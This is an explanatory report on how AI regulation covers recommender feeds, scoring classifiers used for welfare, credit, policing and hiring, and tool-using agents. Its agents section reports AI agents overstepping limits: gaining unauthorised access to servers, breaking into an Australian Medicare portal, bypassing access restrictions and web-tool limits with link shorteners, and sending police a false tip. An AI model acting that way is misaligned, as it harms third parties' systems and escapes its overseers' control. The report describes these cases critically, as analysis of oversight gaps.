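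The asymmetry probably comes in part from the accounts people follow. After the switch, 11.7% of those who started using the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who followed these accounts would keep seeing their posts even if they switched back. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from those who keep the default. They were slightly older and better educated, and although adjusting for such traits did not change the result, the two groups may differ in ways that the survey did not measure.

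An effect of 0.12 SD is small, and is about the smallest effect the Facebook experiment could rule out. The finding also concerns one platform in 2023, whose owner had strong political views. Moving to the ranked feed did not change people's party loyalty or their hostility towards the other party.

Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on that hostility. They used a language model to score political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and treated a post as hostile if it had at least four. For a week, their browser extension either pushed these posts down participants' feeds or added more of them. People who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that American attitudes take about three years to change by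 that much.

Both estimates are uncertain, and the true warming could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Still, the version published in *Science* gives the same shift of about two degrees in each direction, according to Northeastern University. The result is also compatible with the null finding on X, because removing more than 90% of the hostile posts from view, as the extension did, is a far more targeted change than switching to a chronological feed. The extension had no significant effect on how much people used X, which suggests that a platform could demote such posts without greatly reducing use.

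Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger and nearly 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale while scrolling. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked posts made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction over seven weeks. These experiments show short-lived effects on mood and no lasting effect on wellbeing. They are also little help with the dispute over teenagers and social media, because the researchers recruited adults.

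All of these experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so they could miss a large effect. If a ranking formula rewards anger, politicians and journalists may learn to write angrier posts. An experiment on individual readers cannot measure this effect, because the angrier posts would also appear in chronological feeds.

The harm from a feed is more diffuse and harder to observe than the harm from the fake nude images that Grok produced. Victims can point to a fake image, but no user could report that a feed moved their opinion by 0.12 SD. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Incident databases will therefore miss most of this harm, if it exists. But a small effect on each of many millions of people can matter to an election, and a law that applies only after victims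 are identified could not address it.

### Laws that reach recommenders

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover personalised pushing, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and dispatch and decision-making, as well as generation and synthesis. Platforms must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and must not use algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. The rules also cover delivery apps that assign orders to couriers, which have little in common with news feeds beyond the use of an algorithm to make selections.

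The EU's main law on recommenders is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which governs online platforms and search engines. It defines a recommender system by its function, as an automated or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or to determine its order or prominence. Four articles matter most:

- Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main criteria behind their recommendations, why some count more than others, and how users can change them.
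- Article 34 requires very large services to assess at least once a year the systemic risks that they create, including through the design of their recommenders.
- Article 35 requires those services to reduce the risks, for example by changing the recommender.
- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.

In the example of the two posts, Article 27 would require the platform to disclose that replies raise a post's score, but not to publish the weight of 5. Under Articles 34 and 35, a very large platform would also have to consider whether that weight was pushing angry posts up everyone's feed, and lower it if necessary.

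If turning off a ranked feed does not reverse its influence, as the evidence from X suggests, the alternative feed required by Article 38 helps new users more than those who have spent years following accounts that the ranked feed suggested. The alternative also helps only if users can keep it on. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram make a lasting choice of a feed without profiling, because the apps kept returning them to the default.

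The European Commission has begun to use the articles on risk as well. In January 2026 it extended an existing investigation of X to cover the risks from its recommender, including those from its switch to a model based on Grok. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the law because features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations made the app addictive. TikTok has the right to contest this view. Proving a systemic risk to a legal standard will be difficult if the scientific evidence remains as mixed as it is on attitudes and wellbeing.

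The AI Act adds little regulation of recommender systems. In its 2023 position, the European Parliament wanted to classify those of very large social networks as high-risk, but the final Act does not list them as such.

The DSA's rules depend on what a service does and how many people it reaches, so they can also cover generative AI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors, elections and users' mental wellbeing.

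The threshold for designation under the DSA is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT met that definition once it could search the web, even though it writes answers instead of listing links. Vermeulen and Lemoine take the designation as confirmation that the DSA is technologically neutral, or at least that it can cover services that did not exist when legislators wrote it.

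ChatGPT now falls under both the AI Act's marking duty, because it generates text, and the DSA, because it searches the web. When someone asks it which candidate has the better housing policy, its choice of sources can matter as much as the wording of the answer, and recommender systems make the same kind of choice.

### Recommenders that generate

Engineers have recently begun to build recommenders the way they build language models. HSTU, a design Meta published in 2024, treats a person's past items and reactions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. It can predict the next item or the person's reaction to a given item, so it can do either a generative or a discriminative job.

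Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with hundreds of millions of daily users, replaced the usual series of separate retrieval and ranking models with a single generative model (Deng, Wang and colleagues, *OneRec*, 2025). The model cannot have a separate token for each video, because there are billions of them and users keep adding more. The engineers instead give each video a "semantic ID", a short series of tokens that runs from coarse to fine (*OneRec Technical Report*, 2025). Similar videos share their first tokens. Three tokens with 1,000 possible values each could distinguish a billion videos.

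To recommend a video, the model generates an ID one token at a time:

p(video | history) = p(t₁ | history) · p(t₂ | history, t₁) · p(t₃ | history, t₁, t₂)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to a token that mostly covers cooking videos, then 0.2 to one for noodle dishes, then 0.1 to one that identifies a particular clip. The clip's probability is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006. The three tokens form the clip's ID, which the system looks up to play the existing video. A language model writes an email in the same way, one token at a time, except that its finished sequence is the text itself rather than an ID.

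OneRec also generates a whole list of videos at once, so the choice of each video can depend on the others. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes how OneRec's engineers then use a reward model to score possible lists and train the generator to prefer those with higher scores. Deng and colleagues report that the system increased watch time by 1.6%, a substantial gain for an app of that size.

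A model's origin can be misleading about what it does. X adapted its current ranking model from Grok-1, an earlier version of the model behind the Grok chatbot, but uses it as a classifier. The model takes in a user's history and a candidate post and returns the probabilities of the 15 reactions. It doesn't generate posts or IDs.

Other systems combine the two approaches. *UniSGR* (2026) notes that generative recommenders are still poor at ranking, and trains a single system to generate IDs and to rank the results discriminatively. Such a system is both generative and discriminative, so classifying it as one or the other is not useful.

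The redesign changes very little for users. A platform with enough computing power could use OneRec's model to calculate the probability of every video and sort by it, producing an ordinary ranked feed. If the platform rewards watch time, either kind of model will learn to favour whatever keeps people watching. A more accurate model may do so more effectively, but that is a reason to examine what the platform rewards and how well the system achieves it, whether the model is generative or discriminative.

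Laws that define generative AI by its output would normally not cover OneRec, because a list of IDs is not text, audio or video. A law that used "generative" in the statistical sense would cover OneRec but not the ranking models it replaced, even though both choose from the same videos for the same purpose. The DSA and China's 2022 provisions avoid this problem because they apply to systems that select and order items, whatever method they use.

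The redesign does make some systems harder to inspect. In the older design, an auditor who obtained the weights could see that a reply counted five times as much as a like. In a system like OneRec, a reward model does part of this weighting, and the auditor has to test the model to find out what it scores highly. X has kept its weighted formula but relies more on a large neural network. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than it appears, because earlier versions openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, while in the current one the model makes the selection.

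Recommenders that also generated the items they recommend would be a larger change. OneRec can only choose among videos already uploaded. A system that generated a new video for each user could keep altering the plot, the faces and the political message in response to that person's reactions, and no other viewer could notice. The laws on generated content would require labels on such a feed, but viewers would learn from them only that a video was synthetic, not why the system had made it that way.

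## Classifiers and scoring systems that decide about people

A prediction about a person can lead to a refused loan, a fraud investigation or an arrest, whereas when a recommender makes the same kind of prediction about a post and gets it wrong, the user loses a few seconds. Most systems that make predictions about people are discriminative classifiers. They return a number or a category, so laws that define AI by the content it produces generally don't cover them.

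### From a score to a decision

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen applications for welfare. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the model calculated a risk score from 15 features of each applicant, such as their total assets and the number of addresses on file. Applications with high scores went to the city's investigators, who can request bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit a home unannounced. An investigation may delay payments that applicants need.

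The model produces only the score. Officials choose the features, the threshold above which a score counts as high, and what happens to people who score above it.

Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a welfare office has 10,000 files, of which 1% are fraudulent, and its model detects 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of the honest files. The model would flag 90 fraudulent files and 495 honest ones.

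| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 495 are wrong, or about 85%. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that the model classifies 95% of files correctly. (A program that flagged nobody would get 99% right.)

The flag is about as informative as the word "prize" in the spam example. "Prize" was 20 times as common in spam as in other mail, and a flag is 18 times as common among fraudulent files as among honest ones. But an email containing "prize" had a 90% probability of being spam, while a flagged file has a 15% probability of being fraudulent. The probabilities differ because 30% of the office's mail was spam, while only 1% of these files are fraudulent. This share of cases that are positive to begin with is called the base rate.

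Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but misses more fraud. If the office flags only the highest scores, it might catch 60 of the 100 fraudulent files and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones. It would then make 99 false accusations instead of 495, but miss 40 frauds instead of 10.

The harm from the wrong flags depends on what the office does with them. The 495 errors take up some staff time if a caseworker rereads each file, but 495 honest households lose their income if the office stops payments before checking.

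### What the software did and what officials did

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known example of the second approach. The national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles meant to reveal fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

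Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority's model gave each application a risk score and treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but received no explanation for the scores. Officials stopped payments and often demanded the whole allowance back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small paperwork mistake.

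The model was only partly responsible for the scandal. Some accusations came from investigations of entire childminding agencies, and officials, backed for years by the courts, insisted on full repayment. This very harsh policy would still have ruined families if officials had picked them at random, but the model caused it to fall disproportionately on people without Dutch citizenship.

Amsterdam designed Smart Check with this history in mind. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It also defined fairness in advance as honest applicants from different groups being equally likely to be wrongly investigated.

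The first version failed this test in May 2022. It wrongly flagged people from non-Western countries at almost double the rate for Westerners, and was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It had no access to nationality or gender, but other features evidently carried the same information. The city also measured the errors of its human caseworkers, which few authorities do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

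Engineers then changed how much weight past cases from each group had in training, and the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared at first. But in a pilot with real applications some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

A committee representing benefit recipients had objected for a different reason, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. With the error rates from the earlier example, a base rate of 3% would still make 64% of the flags wrong. The project's defence was that the existing process was no better in this respect, since more than half of the city's investigations already found no wrongdoing. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, an employee also had to check what the model flagged, so nobody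 could lose their benefits because of a high score alone.

Amsterdam was unusually careful. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

Face recognition has the same base-rate problem on a larger scale. The software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for the most similar lists in a database. If it wrongly matches one face in a million, a search of 10 million photographs will return about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the database.

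In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Its report described the match as an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody after his arrest.

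By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches. In most of them, police had skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. The true number is certainly higher, because police often don't disclose that they used the software. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran.

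In Detroit the software also made the later identification less reliable. It had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so a witness relying on the same video was likely to pick him too. In a 2024 settlement the city promised not to arrest people based on a face recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. The settlement restricts how officers use a match but does not regulate the model itself.

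### European rules based on use

The AI Act regulates such systems by what people use them for. Its original eight prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, are in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke. Two of them concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The other six cover systems that score, sort or recognise people:

- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context;
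- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live face recognition by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people.

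None of the eight requires a system to generate content, unlike the two newer bans on sexual material, which have applied since December 2026.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including hiring, admission to schools, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. (The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.) A listed system is exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment, but one that profiles people is always high-risk. Smart Check would almost certainly have been high-risk, since it used personal data to estimate how likely each applicant was to have submitted a faulty application.

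The provider of a high-risk system must test it before release against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. The training data must be representative, and the provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act doesn't specify how many wrong flags are acceptable, so two cities could set very different limits. Checking for bias can require data the model never used, such as the nationality data Amsterdam needed to find the bias against non-Western applicants. Article 4a, added in 2026, lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if other data won't do and strict safeguards are in place.

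Europe's older protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but in contract and consent cases a person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

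The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation can have an employee approve each score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

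This ruling addresses how a score leads to action more closely than the text of Article 22 does, but it does not settle the hardest cases. A lender who refuses nearly everyone below a certain score draws strongly on it, but a welfare investigator who opens a file because of a score and then spends a week gathering evidence may not. The person who complains also has to find out how much weight the score carried, and the organisation holds that information.

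### Content first, decisions later

The high-risk duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending regulation postponed them by sixteen months.

| Rules in the AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original eight prohibitions | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Marking of generated content | August 2026, or December 2026 for systems already on the market |
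| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 |

A job applicant in December 2026 may therefore receive a rejection letter written by a chatbot whose maker must mark the text as artificial, but the maker of the tool that ranked her last will have another year before the Act requires it to test for bias. The delay also affects face recognition. The ban on live searches by police already applies, but searches of stored images, like the one in Detroit, are classed as high-risk rather than banned. The Act's rule that police may not make an adverse decision based solely on such a search will not apply until December 2027.

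White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that many of the technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures for high-risk systems were still under development, so the order doesn't show that legislators considered generated content more dangerous. A duty to mark a picture is easier to specify than a duty to make a hiring tool acceptably fair. The GDPR, discrimination law and the Act's first prohibitions already give some protection to people who face automated decisions.

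But those laws mostly help someone who already suspects that something went wrong. The applicant can read the letter and judge it herself, but she can't see her score or compare it with other applicants' scores. Testing before release matters most for this kind of system, and the EU has delayed it the longest. The GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and White & Case report that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them in the summer of 2026.

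### Scores in American law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion software that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". This makes it almost the reverse of a law on generative AI, since a tool that wrote three paragraphs about each candidate without scoring, classifying or recommending them might fall outside it.

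Employers must have an independent auditor examine such a tool every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%), the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool, though the employer may face a discrimination claim.

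The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from 18. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because some may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it didn't apply to them. It does show that defining the output precisely is not much use if each employer can interpret the rest of the definition in its own favour.

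Colorado passed a more ambitious law, the 2024 AI Act, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take care to prevent discrimination, and to assess and manage the risks. Industry lobbied against it, the governor who signed it asked for changes, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement after a joint request from xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general.

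In May the state replaced the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists the requirements that were removed, including the duty of care and the impact assessments. The new law instead gives individuals rights. An organisation must tell people that it uses automated technology in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or public benefits. If the outcome is bad for someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can then have factual errors corrected and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

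Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines the technology it covers as anything that processes personal data to "generate output", including predictions, classifications, rankings and scores. The output must also materially influence a consequential decision, which excludes trivial and clerical uses. The word "generate" again doesn't separate generative from discriminative AI, so the bill uses exemptions to do so. A chatbot that answers consumers' questions is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use.

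Colorado's law also exempts technology used for fraud prevention, so an agency could plausibly argue that the law doesn't cover a tool like Smart Check, even though it names public benefits as a protected field. The right of correction doesn't extend to scores. A flagged applicant could correct a wrong address, but could not demand that the agency change a risk score calculated from accurate data.

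Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that California's threshold is much higher, because its rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands a tool's ranking, weighs it against the other evidence and has the authority to depart from it, Colorado's law probably applies to the tool, but California's rules don't.

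Colorado was still revising its detailed rules in the autumn. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. Individuals can't sue under the law, so its effect will depend heavily on how the attorney general chooses to enforce it.

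American bank regulators issued new guidance in April 2026 on managing the risk that a bank's models are wrong or misused. It covers ordinary credit scores but explicitly excludes generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". Generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope" because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

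The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and it is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general expectations about risk management still apply to generative AI, and the regulators plan to ask for public comment on it. But according to American Banker, the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. A bank that replaces its credit formula with a language model loses the specific advice on validation, even though the language model is harder to validate.

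### The same CV, scored two ways

An employer wants to decide which applicants to interview. In the first version of an invented example, it uses logistic regression with two features:

p(interview|x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2 + 0.3 × years of experience + 0.8 × degree))

An applicant with five years of experience and a degree scores −2 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 57%. Without the degree, the score is −0.5 and the probability is 38%. If the threshold is 50%, anyone with the formula can see that the degree decides the outcome for this applicant.

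In the second version, the employer pastes the whole CV and a job description into a general chatbot, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and interviews everyone who scores above 50. The applicant, the decision and the possible harm are the same as in the first version.

| Rule | Logistic regression | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 | The same |
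| GDPR, Article 22 | If the decision is solely automated | The same |
| Local Law 144 | If the score substantially assists or replaces human judgement | The same |
| Colorado's new law | From January 2027 | The same for the employer |
| AI Act, general-purpose duties | None | On the maker of the language model |
| US bank guidance, if the file were a loan application | Covered | Not covered |

The laws on decisions apply to the employer in the same way under either scoring method. The rules on general-purpose AI add duties for a firm further up the supply chain, but those duties don't include checking how the model ranks this employer's applicants. Only the bank guidance treats the two methods differently because one is generative.

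However, the same duties are harder to fulfil with a chatbot than with the regression. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool takes on the provider's duties under the AI Act, because it has changed the system's purpose. It would then be responsible for the quality of training data it has never seen. In Colorado, a human reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind a score. These are experience and the degree for the regression, but for the chatbot they could be anything in the CV, including the applicant's name.

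Researchers have tested how much names matter by changing only the name on a CV. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 invented CVs. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models gave somewhat higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. At a given score threshold, the differences changed the chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

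*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested language models that other developers had adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers, so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of cases and names associated with women in only 11.1%. Most output-based definitions of generative AI exclude these models because they don't generate text, although they were adapted from a model that does.

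The disagreement about women probably reflects differences in models and tasks, and it means an employer can't rely on a published result for its own tool. Results also change with the details of the test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions to avoid discrimination worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, this time in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning showed no sign that race or gender had played a part.

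The language model is therefore harder to evaluate, mainly because the test results go out of date sooner. An auditor can calculate the same impact ratios for both tools, and swapping names is easier with the chatbot, which reads the whole CV, than with the regression, which has no field for a name. The regression can still discriminate through its other features, as Smart Check did, but its scores stay the same until someone changes the formula. The chatbot's scores depend on the prompt, the job description, random variation between runs and updates by its maker. An employer with ten job descriptions, three versions of the prompt and two model updates a year would have 60 combinations to test, compared with one formula for the regression. New York's annual audit suits the formula much better than the chatbot.

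## Agents that use tools

An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. For example, an agent can score CVs and then send the invitations and rejections, which an employer using a chatbot would still have to send. Most systems now sold as agents use large language models, so laws on generative AI usually cover them. But much of the harm they can do comes from what other software does with the text they generate.

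### From text to action

In an invented example, a hotel chain gives a language model access to its reservations. A customer with a room for two nights from 3 March asks to come a week later. The agent handles the request in a loop:

1. Software sends the model the customer's message, the hotel's instructions and descriptions of three tools, which look up a booking, check availability and change a booking.
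2. The model generates a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and the details it needs, such as `check_availability(arrival="10 March", nights=2)`.
3. The software recognises the format and sends the request to the reservations database.
4. The database returns a result, which the software adds to the model's input as more text. The room is free but costs €40 more.
5. The model continues from this longer text. It can ask the customer about the price, or generate another call, such as `change_booking(ref="K7Q2", arrival="10 March", nights=2)`.

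The loop ends when the model generates an ordinary reply instead of a tool call. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the same cycle and stress that the surrounding program turns a language model into an agent. The model still only predicts the next token.

The last call would do nothing if it appeared in a chat window, but in the loop it gives up one room, reserves another and adds €40 to the bill. Labelling the call as AI-generated would make no difference, because the customer never sees it and the database would process it anyway. A content filter would not flag a date and a reference number, even if the number belonged to another guest's booking.

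The hotel could also build this agent without generating text, by training a discriminative model to estimate p(action | conversation) for each permitted action. The agent would carry out the most probable action and reply with sentences written by the hotel's staff. It would handle unusual requests badly, but it would change this customer's booking in the same way.

### The same model with different access

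The hotel's choices largely determine how much damage the model can do. If the model confuses two bookings in one request out of 1,000, and the chain handles 10,000 requests a day, it will make about 10 such errors a day.

| What the software lets the model do | Likely result of ten mistakes a day |
|---|---|
| Look up bookings | Ten customers see a stranger's details |
| Change a booking once the customer confirms | One wrong change, if customers catch nine in ten |
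| Change a booking without confirmation | Ten wrong changes |
| Cancel whole group bookings without confirmation | Up to ten groups without rooms |

The model and its error rate are the same in every row. Memory adds another risk. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, as Osmond and Jego point out, so an agent "remembers" only because software stores text and adds it to a later input. If a customer once accepted a €40 increase and the agent saves a note that she accepts any increase up to €100, it may charge her for the next change without asking. A developer who tests one conversation at a time would miss this error.

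An agent's network access can determine whether a security exercise becomes a real intrusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In a properly isolated test, the same commands could not have reached a real system.

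Nobody at Anthropic noticed the four incidents at the time. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only after discovering in August that the scan had missed some. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

### Two disclosures from 2026

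Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

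OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, by email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The company had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not send the email until 10 September. Staff at Services Australia first saw it the following afternoon.

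In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI also said that the model in the Medicare breach was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products.

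The duties on generated content described earlier would not have helped, even if they had all applied in Australia. China's main rules cover only public services, California's labelling duties don't apply to text, and the duties in Utah and the EU are meant to prevent deception. Each of the agent's requests began as a tool call, which is generated text, but the harm did not depend on anyone mistaking that text for a human's.

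Laws against unauthorised access fit better because they target the act. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* examines how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply to such incidents. But hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break in.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups further cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local governments in the United States. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

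*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, notes that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose in ordinary tasks such as web searches, form filling and data collection. Most involved what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

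In one case, the content itself was part of the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A visible label could have helped, because an officer who knew a machine had written the tip could have discarded it. A hidden mark of the kind the EU requires would help less, since a short message typed into a web form may not preserve it and the officer would need software to read it. Labels would not have addressed the server commands or the restricted data. Even with the tip, the mistake was submitting it, because the same text would have misled nobody if only a tester had seen it.

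These incidents partly support Osmond and Jego, who argue that permissions, instructions and the surrounding code determine an agent's risk. They blame the developer's access controls when an agent reaches data it doesn't need. Stricter controls would have prevented the breach. But an agent researching medical spending has a good reason to visit a public statistics portal, and the flaw was in someone else's server. With the same permissions, a model that stopped at barriers would not have caused the breach, so the model's tendencies also affect the risk.

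Anthropic's response addresses both causes. The company believes that clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures. It also expects people to keep giving agents ambiguous tasks, so it combines such limits with further training and with classifiers that monitor for unwanted behaviour. Classifiers are discriminative systems, so a discriminative system may be one of the main safeguards on a generative one.

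### Where agents fit in the AI Act

The EU has no separate legal regime for agents. The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" sufficient, according to the law firm Steptoe's *AI Agents*. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that takes in information from its environment and acts in ways that may affect it. The Commission adds that an agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose model, and that it will also count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

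Different chapters of the Act therefore apply to the model and to the finished agent (Staes-Polet, 2025, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*). The maker of the language model behind the hotel's agent has the duties of a provider of a general-purpose model. The Act requires little of the agent itself beyond telling customers that they are dealing with AI, because hotel booking is not a high-risk use.

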